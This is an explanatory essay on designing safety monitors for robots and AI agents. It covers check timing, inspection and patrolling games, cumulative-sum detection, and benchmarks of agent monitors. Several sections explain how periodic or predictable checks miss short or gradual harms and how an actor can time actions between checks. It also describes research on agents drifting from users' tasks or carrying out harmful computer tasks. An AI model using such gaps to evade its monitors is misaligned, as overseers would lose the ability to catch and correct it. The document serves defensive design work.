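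Action chunks make pre-execution checks easier, because the controller has already generated the next second or so of movement. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each proposed chunk together with the instruction, the camera image and the robot's joint positions. If the monitor rejects the chunk, the controller proposes another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

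Their monitor let through 2% of the invalid chunks in a test set, and it raised the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed from 30.79% to 37.62%. The gain is modest partly because rejecting a bad chunk helps only if the controller can propose a better one. For irreversible acts, 2% may be too many, since a robot that proposed 1,000 invalid cuts would still make about 20 of them.

Each check took 183.9 ms on average. If the robot waits for the verdict before every one-second chunk, its work takes about 18% longer. If the example robot keeps driving while it waits, it travels another 18 cm before the verdict arrives, and by then the image used for the check is about 184 ms older.

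The robot can also carry out only part of a chunk, up to a stopping point set by a monitor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, trained a monitor to predict what the controller would perceive after each possible stopping point, and whether it could still complete the task from there. The robot then runs the longest part that scores well enough. The table shows their results for a version of π0.5 that plans 50 steps at a time.

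| Steps carried out before a new look | Simulated tasks completed | Plans per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.15% | 38.1 |
| 10 | 87.45% | 19.2 |
| 30 | 72.55% | 7.8 |
| 50 | 56.80% | 5.4 |
| Varies, chosen by AutoHorizon | 94.45% | 12.7 |
| Varies, chosen by the new monitor | 94.65% | 14.0 |

Running the whole chunk unobserved was clearly worse than stopping early, and varying the length worked better than any fixed length tested. The evidence that predicting the consequences helps is weaker, because AutoHorizon, an earlier method that chooses the length from the controller's internal attention patterns, did almost as well with fewer plans. These figures measure completed tasks, not irreversible mistakes, so a designer would have to test the monitor separately on acts such as cutting.

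*CheckVLA* (2026) instead compares the predicted result of a chunk with what the robot observes while carrying it out. This can detect surprises that no earlier check could have predicted, but it suits movements that the robot can still correct. A robot using a blade might not detect a mismatch until it has already cut a cable.

### Driving a rover from another planet

Spacecraft operators rely on checks before execution because their signals take so long to arrive. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If a rover began sinking into sand, engineers on Earth would find out twenty minutes later at best, and their command to stop would take another twenty to arrive. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

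On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the drives covered 210 m and 246 m. Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints from orbital images and terrain slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables.

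The second drive took two and a half hours, so the rover covered about 66 m on average in the forty minutes a signal needs for a round trip. Checks from Earth, however frequent, could not have protected it from a hazard a few metres ahead. The rover's own navigation system provides the fast layer of checking by steering around obstacles between waypoints, while the check on Earth covers the whole route.

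The engineers also had images taken from the ground, which the AI lacked. These showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such a plan would fail. But a second look at the same orbital images might have missed the ripples again, so a pre-execution check should use different information from the planner where possible.

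### When a bad result should end the mission

A robot that can stand still safely should usually stop after a bad check. A drone has to reach a landing place first, and it may fail on the way. Researchers in reliability engineering use mission-abort models to study whether to stop or continue. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 59 articles. The models typically either maximise the chance of completing the mission while keeping the chance of survival above a set limit, or minimise the total expected cost.

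Suppose a check finds a defect that will make the drone's motor fail after 30 minutes on average, with failure equally likely at every moment. Flying home takes 12 minutes, and finishing the delivery and landing there takes 8. The drone has a 33% chance of crashing if it turns back and a 23% chance if it carries on, so turning back is more dangerous.

Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*. In their model, aborting is never worthwhile beyond a certain point in a mission. Even before that point, it is not optimal to always abort once a defect is certain, because the machine may also fail during the rescue.

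Inspections can also be wrong. Levitin, Xing and Huang (2019), in *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures*, calculate when to inspect if a positive result ends the mission. Each extra inspection can find a real defect, but it can also raise a false alarm that ends a healthy mission. Levitin and Xing (2026), in *Optimal inspection timing in missions with expected profit-based abort policy*, base the decision to abort on expected profit.

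Rodrigues and colleagues found no evidence that anyone uses these models in practice. The models also mostly weigh completing the mission against losing the machine. If a drone could fall on somebody, the operator should first compare the danger to people along each route, because a short flight over a crowd may be more dangerous than a longer one over fields.

### Approving too much

One objection to pre-execution checks is that a robot that needs permission for every act is hardly autonomous, and a person who approves hundreds of acts a day will stop reading them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, agree that constant approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend asking for approval mainly before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects other people. Among 63 public papers and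 documents about AI agents, they found only six with a clear account of where approval takes place, and two with a clear account of recovery.

*MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that takes this selective approach. The system blocks an irreversible action, such as a refund, while the belief behind it is still provisional, but lets reversible actions through without this check.

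Selective approval rules can still cause too many interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs by software agents, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have reduced the requests to 1,087. But in a separate set of attacks, it would have stopped only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while the full rules stopped all 29. The full rules' advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because 11 of the 29 depend on the assumption that an agent can leak data just by opening a web page.

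The example robot has an easier task, because it mostly moves boxes. Suppose ten such robots each place a box every minute and cut two straps an hour, and a person needs 15 s to approve an act. Approving every placement would take two and a half hours of work per hour, while approving only the cuts would take five minutes. A program could reduce this further by approving the cut when it recognises the strap with confidence and sending only doubtful cases to a person. If nobody answers, the robot should leave the strap uncut and move on to other boxes.

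## Harmful actions short enough to fit between two checks

Requiring approval works for acts that a designer can identify in advance, such as cutting a strap. The swing across the aisle is harder to identify, because the example robot's arm moves loads all day and few of its movements go wrong. A monitor that checks at intervals observes the swing only if a check falls within the 0.8 s it lasts.

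### The chance of missing a short event

Suppose a swing starts at a random moment and the monitor checks at even intervals. The wait until the next check is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T, and the monitor misses the swing if the wait is longer than the swing. For an event of length h, shorter than T, this gives:

chance of a miss = 1 − h/T

If h is at least as long as T, a check always falls within the event and the chance of a miss is zero.

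Checks can also come at random times that average T apart and do not depend on one another. To find the chance of a miss, divide the event into many short moments of length d. Each moment contains a check with probability d/T, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − d/T) multiplied by itself h/d times. As the moments get shorter, this approaches:

chance of a miss = e^(−h/T)

| Average interval | Swings missed, even checks | Swings missed, random checks |
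|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0% | 14% |
| 0.8 s | 0% | 37% |
| 1 s | 20% | 45% |
| 2 s | 60% | 67% |
| 5 s | 84% | 85% |

Random checks miss more than evenly spaced ones because they sometimes bunch together and leave longer gaps. The difference is large when the interval is close to the length of the event and small when the interval is much longer. A monitor with random timing would need almost six checks a second to miss only 1% of swings, while one with even timing misses none at 1.25 checks a second.

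These figures assume that one image is enough. But an image of the arm above the aisle might just show it reaching for a box, so the monitor may need two images of the same swing to measure how fast the arm is moving. To get two every time, it must check at least every 0.4 s. If it checks every 0.5 s, it gets two images of only 60% of swings, and if it checks every second, it never gets two.

A monitor may also observe the swing too late to stop it. If the arm's brakes must come on within 0.4 s of the start to keep the load away from somebody in the aisle, and the monitor has a latency of 0.1 s, it must observe the swing within the first 0.3 s. A monitor that checks every second would then observe 80% of swings but stop only 30% of all swings in time. To stop them all, it must check every 0.3 s, or every 0.15 s if it needs two images. In general, if a monitor needs several observations, the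 longest safe interval between checks is the interval for one observation divided by the number needed. HD-Guard, which gained little on HomeSafe-Bench from more images a second, would respond long after the swing was over.

### Events that tend to follow a check

The 20% figure for evenly spaced checks depends on the swing starting at a random moment. Warehouse machines often work in cycles, and a cycle can line up with the checks. Suppose the robot shelves a box every 10 s, the monitor checks every 5 s, and both run on the same clock. If a worn joint makes the arm swing one second after a check, it will do so in every later cycle too. The monitor will never observe a swing, for the same reason that aliasing can make a shaking arm look still.

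Random checks at the same average rate miss 85% of these swings. Each swing is a new chance to catch the fault, so the monitor has a 96% chance of observing at least one of 20 swings.

Running the robot and the monitor on separate clocks does not solve the problem quickly. If the robot takes 10.01 s per box, each swing comes 0.01 s later relative to the checks than the one before. The monitor could miss 420 swings in a row, which takes just over 70 minutes, and then observe the next 80. The long-run miss rate is still 84%, matching the formula, but in a one-hour test of about 360 swings, the monitor might observe as many as 80 or none at all.

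A person who knows the timetable can also time a harmful action to fall between checks, as a thief waits for a guard to pass. Mathematicians have studied this kind of timing in most detail for patrols and treaty inspections.

### What patrolling games add

*Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) considers a guard who moves between sites and an attacker who needs a certain time alone at one of them. One of the paper's games has a simple solution. Suppose a museum has ten rooms in a ring, the guard spends a minute in each, and a thief needs four minutes alone in one room.

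The guard can start in a random room and keep walking round the ring. In any four minutes she visits four of the ten rooms, and each room is equally likely to be among them, so she catches the thief 40% of the time whichever room and moment the thief chooses. She cannot do better against a thief who picks a room at random, because she can visit at most four rooms during the theft, so 40% is the value of the game. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) gives the same kind of solution for a guard who moves continuously round a circle.

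The guard visits each room exactly every ten minutes, and only her starting point is random. As the formula for even checks predicts, she has a 60% chance of missing a four-minute theft. If she chose a new room at random every minute, she would miss 66% of thefts. When nobody can observe the checks, the best schedule may therefore be an even one that starts at a secret, random moment.

An unpredictable patrol is less likely to catch a thief who can see the guard, because he can wait until she leaves a room before he starts. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) models a guard who has to return to a base between visits and an attacker who can see when she is at the site he has chosen. With ten sites and an attack that lasts two periods, the best possible patrol intercepts only 2.6% of attacks, compared with 10% if the attacker cannot see her. To remain unpredictable,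 the guard has to stay at the base for an extra period about half the times she could go out. The paper suggests that real guards wear uniforms mainly to deter attacks, but its model does not include deterrence.

Being visible does not always weaken a monitor this much. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) finds that an attacker who counts passing patrollers gains only a limited advantage, which disappears as the game gets longer. The advantage depends on how much one visit reveals about the next. Checks at independent random times reveal nothing about the next check. If every swing starts just after a check, random checks averaging one a second miss 45% of swings, while evenly spaced checks at the same rate miss all of them.

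### Inspections spread over a year

A theft ends when the thief leaves, but a treaty breach may continue until somebody finds it, so a treaty inspector wants to shorten the time before detection. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces inspection games, a branch of game theory, to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. Their use has since spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

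Suppose an inspector makes one interim inspection during each year and another inspection at the end, and both reveal any violation. If the interim inspection always takes place in the middle of the year, a violation that starts on 1 January or just after that inspection goes undetected for six months. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) shows how to choose the interim date at random. The interim inspection always takes place within the first 7.6 months, and the probability that it takes place within the first t months is ln(12/(12 − t)).

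| Violation starts | Chance that the interim inspection is over | Average time until detection |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 0% | 4.4 months |
| After 3 months | 29% | 4.4 months |
| After 7.6 months | 100% | 4.4 months |
| After 10 months | 100% | 2 months |

Whenever the violator chooses to start, the average delay is at most 4.4 months. With several interim inspections, a single random draw fixes all the dates, and each inspection falls in its own part of the year, much like the guard's even rounds from a random start. With eleven interim inspections, the average delay is about 16 days, compared with 30 days for a monthly timetable that the violator knows.

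This advantage depends on the violator not knowing what remains of the schedule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compares this case with one in which the violator can see the single interim inspection take place before deciding what to do. In the second case, the inspector's best date is fixed again, because an early inspection would reveal that there will be no other until December. With perfect inspections, the best date is the middle of the year, and the delay returns to six months.

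Inspection games also differ from the robot's problem in their aim, which is usually deterrence. In Avenhaus's example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, a passenger gains nothing by travelling without a ticket if the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 is enough. Fines cannot prevent a mechanical fault such as a worn joint, so the robot's designer can use the results about timing but not those about deterrence.

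### Matching inspections to the time a weapon takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to verify that states do not divert material to weapons. Its equivalent of the hazard onset time is the conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, since replaced by a newer one, the time until detection should roughly match the conversion time. The glossary also sets timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors verify that nobody has removed a large amount at once.

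| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are shorter for materials with shorter conversion times, but they do not guarantee detection in time. If a state took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection, it could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. If it took the metal at a random moment and needed ten days, there would be only a one-in-three chance of an inspection during those ten days. For the other materials, each goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time, but guaranteeing detection in time would require a goal no longer than the shortest.

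The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device, so inspectors have somewhat longer than the table suggests before a weapon exists. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, safeguards agreements require the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective. Absolute assurance is impossible, according to the glossary, and safeguards rely partly on the risk of early detection to deter states.

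The agency therefore adds inspections that a state cannot predict. It can carry out some routine inspections without notice, and others at short notice on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines short-notice random inspections with operating data that the plants submit almost in real time. Inspectors can also visit several sites at almost the same time, so that a state cannot move material between them and have it counted twice.

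### Combining even and random checks

A robot's monitor can use the same mixture. The table compares three schedules that all average one check a second.

| Schedule | Misses if the swing starts at random | Misses if it starts just after an even check | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, every second | 20% | 100% | 1 s |
| Random, one a second on average | 45% | No even checks; 45% after any check | No limit |
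| Even every 2 s, plus random checks every 2 s on average | 40% | 67% | 2 s |

A mixture of even and random checks misses twice as many randomly timed swings as the even schedule does, but it will eventually reveal a swing synchronized with the even checks. It also limits the longest gap between checks, which random checks alone cannot do. If the thermal camera checked the battery shelf at random times averaging 80 s apart, 37% of the gaps would be longer than the 80 s limit. When a hazard has a maximum safe interval between checks, the even checks must meet it without relying on the random ones.

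Under all of these schedules, checking every second still misses too many swings to keep somebody in the aisle safe. For events this short, making the evidence last longer usually helps more than changing the schedule.

### Evidence that lasts until somebody reads it

The 2022 glossary calculates the chance of catching an event from how often inspectors check and how long evidence of the event lasts. The h in the formulas is therefore how long the evidence lasts, which can be much longer than the event. If each swing of the arm left a mark that lasted a minute, checking every minute would catch every swing.

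The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes two ways to match monitoring to the length of the action it must detect. The agency's cameras take pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. The intervals are longer in storage areas, where moving material may require a crane and so takes long enough to show up in widely spaced images. Electronic seals suit shorter events. Each seal sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre at short intervals and records the time, date and duration of any opening. An inspector who comes a month later can still see that someone opened a container for a few minutes.

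A robot can carry a peak-recording sensor, a simple device that runs continuously and keeps the highest value since the monitor last read it. An accelerometer that takes 1,000 readings a second takes 800 during a 0.8-second swing, but the monitor has to read only the peak. If it reads the peak once a minute, it detects any swing violent enough to stand out from normal work, however the swings are timed relative to the checks.

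Because such a sensor measures only one quantity, a swing across an empty aisle can produce the same peak as one that passes close to somebody's head. The peak also doesn't show whether the arm swung once or fifty times, so the sensor should count large values and record when each occurred. It should clear the old peak only after the monitor has stored it, and keep any new peak that arrives in the meantime.

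Images can supply the missing context, and the IAEA often analyses them together with radiation readings to find out what caused a change. On the robot, a high reading could make the camera save its last ten seconds of images. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes similar surveillance triggered by radiation readings at uranium enrichment plants. The robot's camera has to be recording already, because one that starts only after the trigger may miss the beginning of the swing or all of it.

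### Why a log comes too late

The arm's brakes had to come on within 0.4 s to prevent the swing. A monitor that reads the logged peak once a minute may not detect the swing until almost a minute afterwards, which is too late to prevent it.

The log still helps engineers work out what caused the swing and fix it. With accurate times, they can match the swing to the action chunk the robot was carrying out, the load it was holding and the software it was running. They can then tell a worn joint from a bad command, which they could not do from a report that the arm "sometimes jerks". The log should be stored outside the robot's main computer so that a crash does not erase the record of what caused it.

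Finding the fault also protects people from later swings. Suppose the arm swings once an hour and each swing has a 1% chance of hitting somebody. If nobody notices the fault, the chance that the arm hits somebody at least once in 24 hours is 21%. If the monitor reads the peak every minute and stops the robot after the first swing, the chance is 1%.

To reduce that last 1%, the designer has to interrupt the swing or make it less harmful. One option is to connect the accelerometer directly to the arm's brakes, so that an abnormal reading stops the arm within a few hundredths of a second. The accelerometer then monitors that one hazard continuously, although a low threshold will stop the arm during ordinary work. The other option is to limit the arm's speed and force so that a brief mistake does little harm. At half the speed, the load has a quarter of the energy and the swing takes 1.6 s, which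 gives a check twice as long to catch it.

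## Harm spread over many steps that each look acceptable

The leaning stack is in full view for minutes, so even a slow monitor can check it many times. The monitor may still miss the danger because no single placement looks wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem in long tasks, where a robot can look competent at each step while hidden risk builds up and causes harm only later.

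Suppose the boxes are 15 cm wide and the example robot places each one 5 mm further out than the one beneath. With 30 boxes, the centre of gravity of the upper boxes reaches the edge of the bottom one, and the stack falls. After each placement, a camera measures how far the new box sticks out past the one beneath. Its random errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm, so about two-thirds of readings are within 10 mm of the true value. The 5 mm offset therefore shifts each reading by only half a standard deviation.

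A monitor without memory compares each reading with a fixed limit and then discards the reading. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 checks, the limit has to be 37 mm. With that limit, the monitor needs about 1,600 placements on average to detect the lean, and it catches only about 2% of leaning stacks before they fall.

More frequent checks don't solve this. If the camera took ten images of each box and their errors were independent, the monitor would still need about 160 placements on average, and it would raise ten times as many false alarms. Lowering the limit to 23 mm would reduce the average to 30 placements but cause a false alarm about once every 100 boxes.

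### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor does much better if it remembers earlier readings. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test for quality control. The test gives each reading a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is for a leaning stack than for a straight one. The score is positive if the reading points to a lean and negative if it points to a straight stack. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the reasoning of language models, gives the rule for combining the scores:

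new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. For this stack, the score is 0.05 times the reading in millimetres, minus 0.125. A reading of 2.5 mm, halfway between the averages for a straight and a leaning stack, scores zero.

| Box | Reading | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 mm | +0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | −8 mm | −0.525 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 mm | +0.625 | 0.625 |
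| 4 | 3 mm | +0.025 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 9 mm | +0.325 | 0.975 |

All five readings are far below 37 mm, so the monitor without memory would not respond to any of them. The scores average −0.125 when the stack is straight, so the sum keeps returning to zero, but they average +0.125 when it leans, so the sum gradually climbs.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that Page's test achieves close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. The average delay is roughly:

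delay ≈ ln(checks between false alarms) / information per check

The information per check is the average score once the stack leans. It equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, which is 0.125 here. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the delay is 9.2/0.125, or about 74 placements. That is much shorter than 1,600 but still too long, because the stack falls after 30 placements.

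The formula slightly overestimates the delay because a threshold of 9.2 produces fewer false alarms than one in 10,000 checks. Lowering the threshold to about 6.6 would raise the rate to exactly one in 10,000 and cut the delay to about 49 placements, which is still too late. *OpenTwin* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different system. A detector for changes in mobile phone networks needed 68.9 samples on average to register a shift of half a standard deviation, but only 2.5 for a shift of three standard deviations.

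Reducing the noise helps a lot because the information depends on the square of the shift. If a better camera halves the errors to 5 mm, the shift becomes one standard deviation, the information per check rises to 0.5, and the delay falls to about 18 placements. The monitor then usually warns in time without checking more often. But 18 is an average, and about one leaning stack in ten would still fall before the alarm.

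Taking four images of each box would also halve the noise if their errors were independent, but often a shadow or a crooked label affects all four. If three-quarters of the variance comes from causes that every image of a box shares, even unlimited images would reduce the delay only from 74 to about 55 placements. A constant error is worse, because if the camera's mounting slips so that every box appears to stick out by 5 mm, a straight stack produces the same readings as a leaning one.

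Improving how a monitor scores each step can matter more than changing how it adds the scores up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested how soon a monitor could detect that a language model had started making things up. A better score for each token cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a cumulative sum cut it by another 4.5.

A monitor can get better information without slowing its checks. Many robot controllers generate a movement by refining random noise in several steps. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate such a controller's uncertainty from how much the refinement changes direction. The controller already calculates these steps, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In their tests, it detected failures about as well as methods that need extra training or repeated computation.

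### Measuring the total instead of each step

A simpler remedy for the stack is to have the camera compare the newest box with the bottom one instead of the box directly beneath it. With the original 10 mm errors and the same 37 mm limit, the total lean exceeds the limit at the eighth placement. Allowing for random errors, the monitor raises an alarm by the tenth placement in more than 99% of leaning stacks. The monitor needs no memory because the earlier boxes are still there to measure.

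Measuring the total lean also catches leans that the cumulative sum wasn't designed to detect. If each box sticks out by 2 mm, the stack falls after 75 boxes. The average score is slightly negative, so the cumulative sum would usually not raise an alarm before the fall, but the total lean passes 37 mm after 19 boxes.

Designers can treat other gradual harms the same way by setting a budget, a limit on a running total. The figures here are illustrative.

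| Quantity | Limit on each step | What can still go wrong | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a shelf | 15 kg per box | Thirty 12 kg boxes overload the shelf | 300 kg in total |
| Solvent used for cleaning | 50 ml per use | Vapour builds up after many uses | 500 ml an hour |
| Force on a fragile crate | 50 N per push | Repeated pushes loosen the joints | 20 pushes above 30 N |
| Distance driven without a position fix | 20 m per trip | Small errors add up until the robot is in the wrong aisle | 100 m between fixes |
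| Heat in the arm's motor | 2 °C per lift | Many lifts in a row damage the motor | 45 °C above the surroundings |

Heat differs from weight because the motor cools between lifts. A monitor that only added up the heat from each lift would eventually stop a robot that was in no danger, so it should reduce the total at the rate the motor cools. If the motor loses 10% of its excess heat each minute, one lift a minute never takes it more than 20 °C above its surroundings. Three lifts a minute take it more than 45 °C above them after 14 minutes, although each lift adds the same 2 °C. The monitor should not reduce the total for a leaning stack, because the stack doesn't straighten itself.

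The alarm also has to come before the budget runs out, since more harm can accumulate while the robot responds. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) describes a monitor that gives this early alarm for a patrolling robot. Each area has a number for the robot's uncertainty about what is happening there, which grows while the robot is elsewhere and shrinks while it observes the area. Before the patrol, a program calculates the set of states from which the robot will stay within all its limits. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the robot leaves this set, even if it hasn't yet exceeded any limit.

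In their example, an area's number can grow by 15% a second, and the limit is 4. The robot moves at up to 0.6 m/s along each axis, so it needs about three seconds to get from the edge of one observation zone to the other, 1.6 m away. To arrive before the number passes 4, the robot has to leave by the time the number reaches 2.6.

Calculating the safe states took about six seconds when the two areas were handled separately and 55 minutes when they were handled together. After that, a check took 0.03 ms. The method assumes that the designer knows how fast each quantity can grow and that the areas don't affect each other. The second assumption is reasonable for the weight on two shelves, but less so for two motors that heat each other.

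### How much history to keep

Page's cumulative sum test stores only one number, a running sum that resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The reset prevents a long run of good placements from delaying the alarm for a new fault. Suppose the robot's gripper starts to slip after 400 good placements. Without the reset, the sum would by then have fallen to about −50, and the monitor would need more than 470 bad placements to raise an alarm. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) shows that the delay in Page's test depends less on when the change happens than the delay with an ordinary sum that runs from the start without resets.

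A designer also has to decide whether each sum tracks a single stack or the robot. The total lean applies to one stack, so it resets to zero when the next one begins. Evidence of a slipping gripper applies to the robot, so the monitor should carry it over from stack to stack. The monitor should save both sums across restarts, or a software update halfway through a stack will erase them. HD-Guard's larger model received only the most recent images, so it could not have kept such a record.

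A test on a real off-road robot shows that more memory is not always better. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) trained a model to estimate twice a second whether the robot was about to enter terrain that a person would judge unsafe. They fed the same scores into five alarm rules and set each rule's threshold to aim for ten false alarms an hour. The robot met 142 hazards at five sites not used in training.

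| Alarm rule | Hazards detected, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 85 |
| Latest score only | 53 |
| Moving average that favours recent scores | 37 |
| Sum of the last eight scores | 26 |
| Running test of how rare the scores so far are in normal driving | 16 |

The cumulative sum did best, but the other three rules with memory did worse than the rule without memory. Kang and Seo subtract a fixed allowance from each score and add the result to the sum. In normal driving, about 97% of scores are below the allowance, so they pull the sum back towards zero. A hazard raises the scores for several seconds, which makes the sum climb. Kang and Seo tuned the allowance on their training sites but report only one setting for each alternative, so tuning the alternatives better might narrow the gap.

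Of the 85 alarms, 64 came more than two seconds before the human operator took over. Two seconds would be enough to stop the example robot, which needs half a second.

Memory can also make false alarms worse. When Kang and Seo trained the model to predict the operator's intervention instead of the first sign of danger, it gave very high scores to real hazards and occasionally to harmless terrain. One very high score on harmless terrain could keep the sum above its threshold for many frames. To stay within the false-alarm limit, they had to raise the threshold so far that the monitor detected only 34 hazards. Capping how much one score can add to the sum might help.

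Even ten false alarms an hour means an interruption every six minutes. *RESCUE* (2026) compared outcomes with and without interventions in 1,562 episodes with AI-controlled robots. Some monitors that looked good on detection and timing still did more harm than good once the comparison included false alarms and the downsides of intervening. False alarms therefore limit how low a designer can set the threshold. Accepting ten times as many would shorten the stack's delay only from 74 placements to about 55.

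### Agents whose steps all look normal

Researchers have found the same weakness in checks on AI agents. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates 161 household tasks with 388 safety risks, many of which appear only partway through. In one task, the agent has to put an apple on a plate but can't see that the plate is stained until it opens the cabinet. If it wipes off the stains after putting the apple on the plate, a check at the end finds nothing wrong. *IS-Bench* therefore ties each check to a particular step, so the plate has to be clean before the apple touches it.

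None of the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, completed more than 40% of the tasks safely. InternVL3-78B met 82% of the conditions that required it to make something safe after a risky step, such as by turning off a stove. It met only 18% of the conditions it had to satisfy before a risky step, which are the ones a final check is most likely to miss. Asking the models to list hazards before starting improved safety by 9.3% on average but reduced task success by 9.4%.

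Sequences are also harder for monitors to judge than single requests. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave AI agents 52 harmful tasks on a computer, such as disabling a firewall, and 52 ordinary harmful requests, such as writing fake news. Four AI monitors typically detected 65–85% of the computer tasks, compared with 83–100% of the ordinary requests. A single step, such as copying a folder of photos, could be a backup or the start of a theft. The two sets contained different tasks, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

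Detection rates improved by up to 13% when monitors first summarised each step and then judged the summaries together. But these rates count only harmful tasks, so they don't show how many harmless ones the monitors would have stopped.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that gradually depart from the user's task while using only legitimate tools. It tested nine measures of single steps with three AI models. The best combination ranked a drifting run above a harmless one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It then scored whole runs by whether the agent kept to its role, pursued the user's goal and had evidence for what it did. These scores ranked the same runs correctly 97–99% of the time.

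Their live monitor keeps a running total of departures on these three points, which slowly decays like the excess heat in the motor. With the two larger models they tried, it scored above 93 out of 100 on a measure of drift detection that penalises both misses and false alarms. It left at least 95.8% of harmless runs alone.

Giving a monitor a longer history was not enough by itself. He and colleagues also tested general safety monitors that saw one step, three steps or the whole run. All scored close to zero on a harder kind of failure, in which an agent keeps doing plausible work without finishing the task or after finishing it. A monitor also needs a rule for what the history should add up to, such as the stack monitor's rule that the total lean should stay near zero.

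A monitor that sees everything can also intervene too often. For *StepSafe*, a monitor that judges each action before an agent carries it out, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) marked the point of no return, the last step at which an intervention could still prevent harm. They compared monitors on 4,033 recorded runs.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, designed to judge whole runs | 4.7% | 65.3% |
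| AgentDoG, designed to judge whole runs | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepGuard, an earlier step-by-step monitor | 32.7% | 21.5% |

The two monitors designed for whole runs missed the fewest harmful runs, but they also stopped most of the safe ones. StepSafe was trained on examples of when to continue, ask the user a question or stop. In a separate analysis of 1,260 harmful runs, it first intervened at the last step where the harm could still be prevented in 29.3% of cases. That timing is good for a software agent, which waits for the verdict, but too late for a robot that keeps moving during the check.

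### When nothing measurable adds up

A total is useful only if it adds up the right quantity. Many robot monitors check the speed of each movement. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested such checks on three robot controllers in 450 simulated episodes. Speed violations scored between 0.41 and 0.69 at predicting task failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. One controller failed 38% of its attempts while making movements that looked physically normal.

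How often the robot's joints reversed direction was a much better predictor, scoring between 0.79 and 0.93. A robot that keeps moving back and forth is probably making no progress, even if each movement is slow and smooth. But Gupta calculated this over complete episodes, so the result doesn't show how early a monitor could have raised a warning. Gupta's toolkit also includes a cumulative sum test, which adds up how often actions look unusual compared with demonstrations, but the paper reports no detection delays for it.

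Sometimes steps are dangerous only in combination. If the robot shelves pool chlorine in the morning and brake fluid beside it in the afternoon, both placements may be within every limit on weight and position, but together the two products can start a fire. No running total would show this, so the monitor needs a record of what is on each shelf and a list of products to keep apart.

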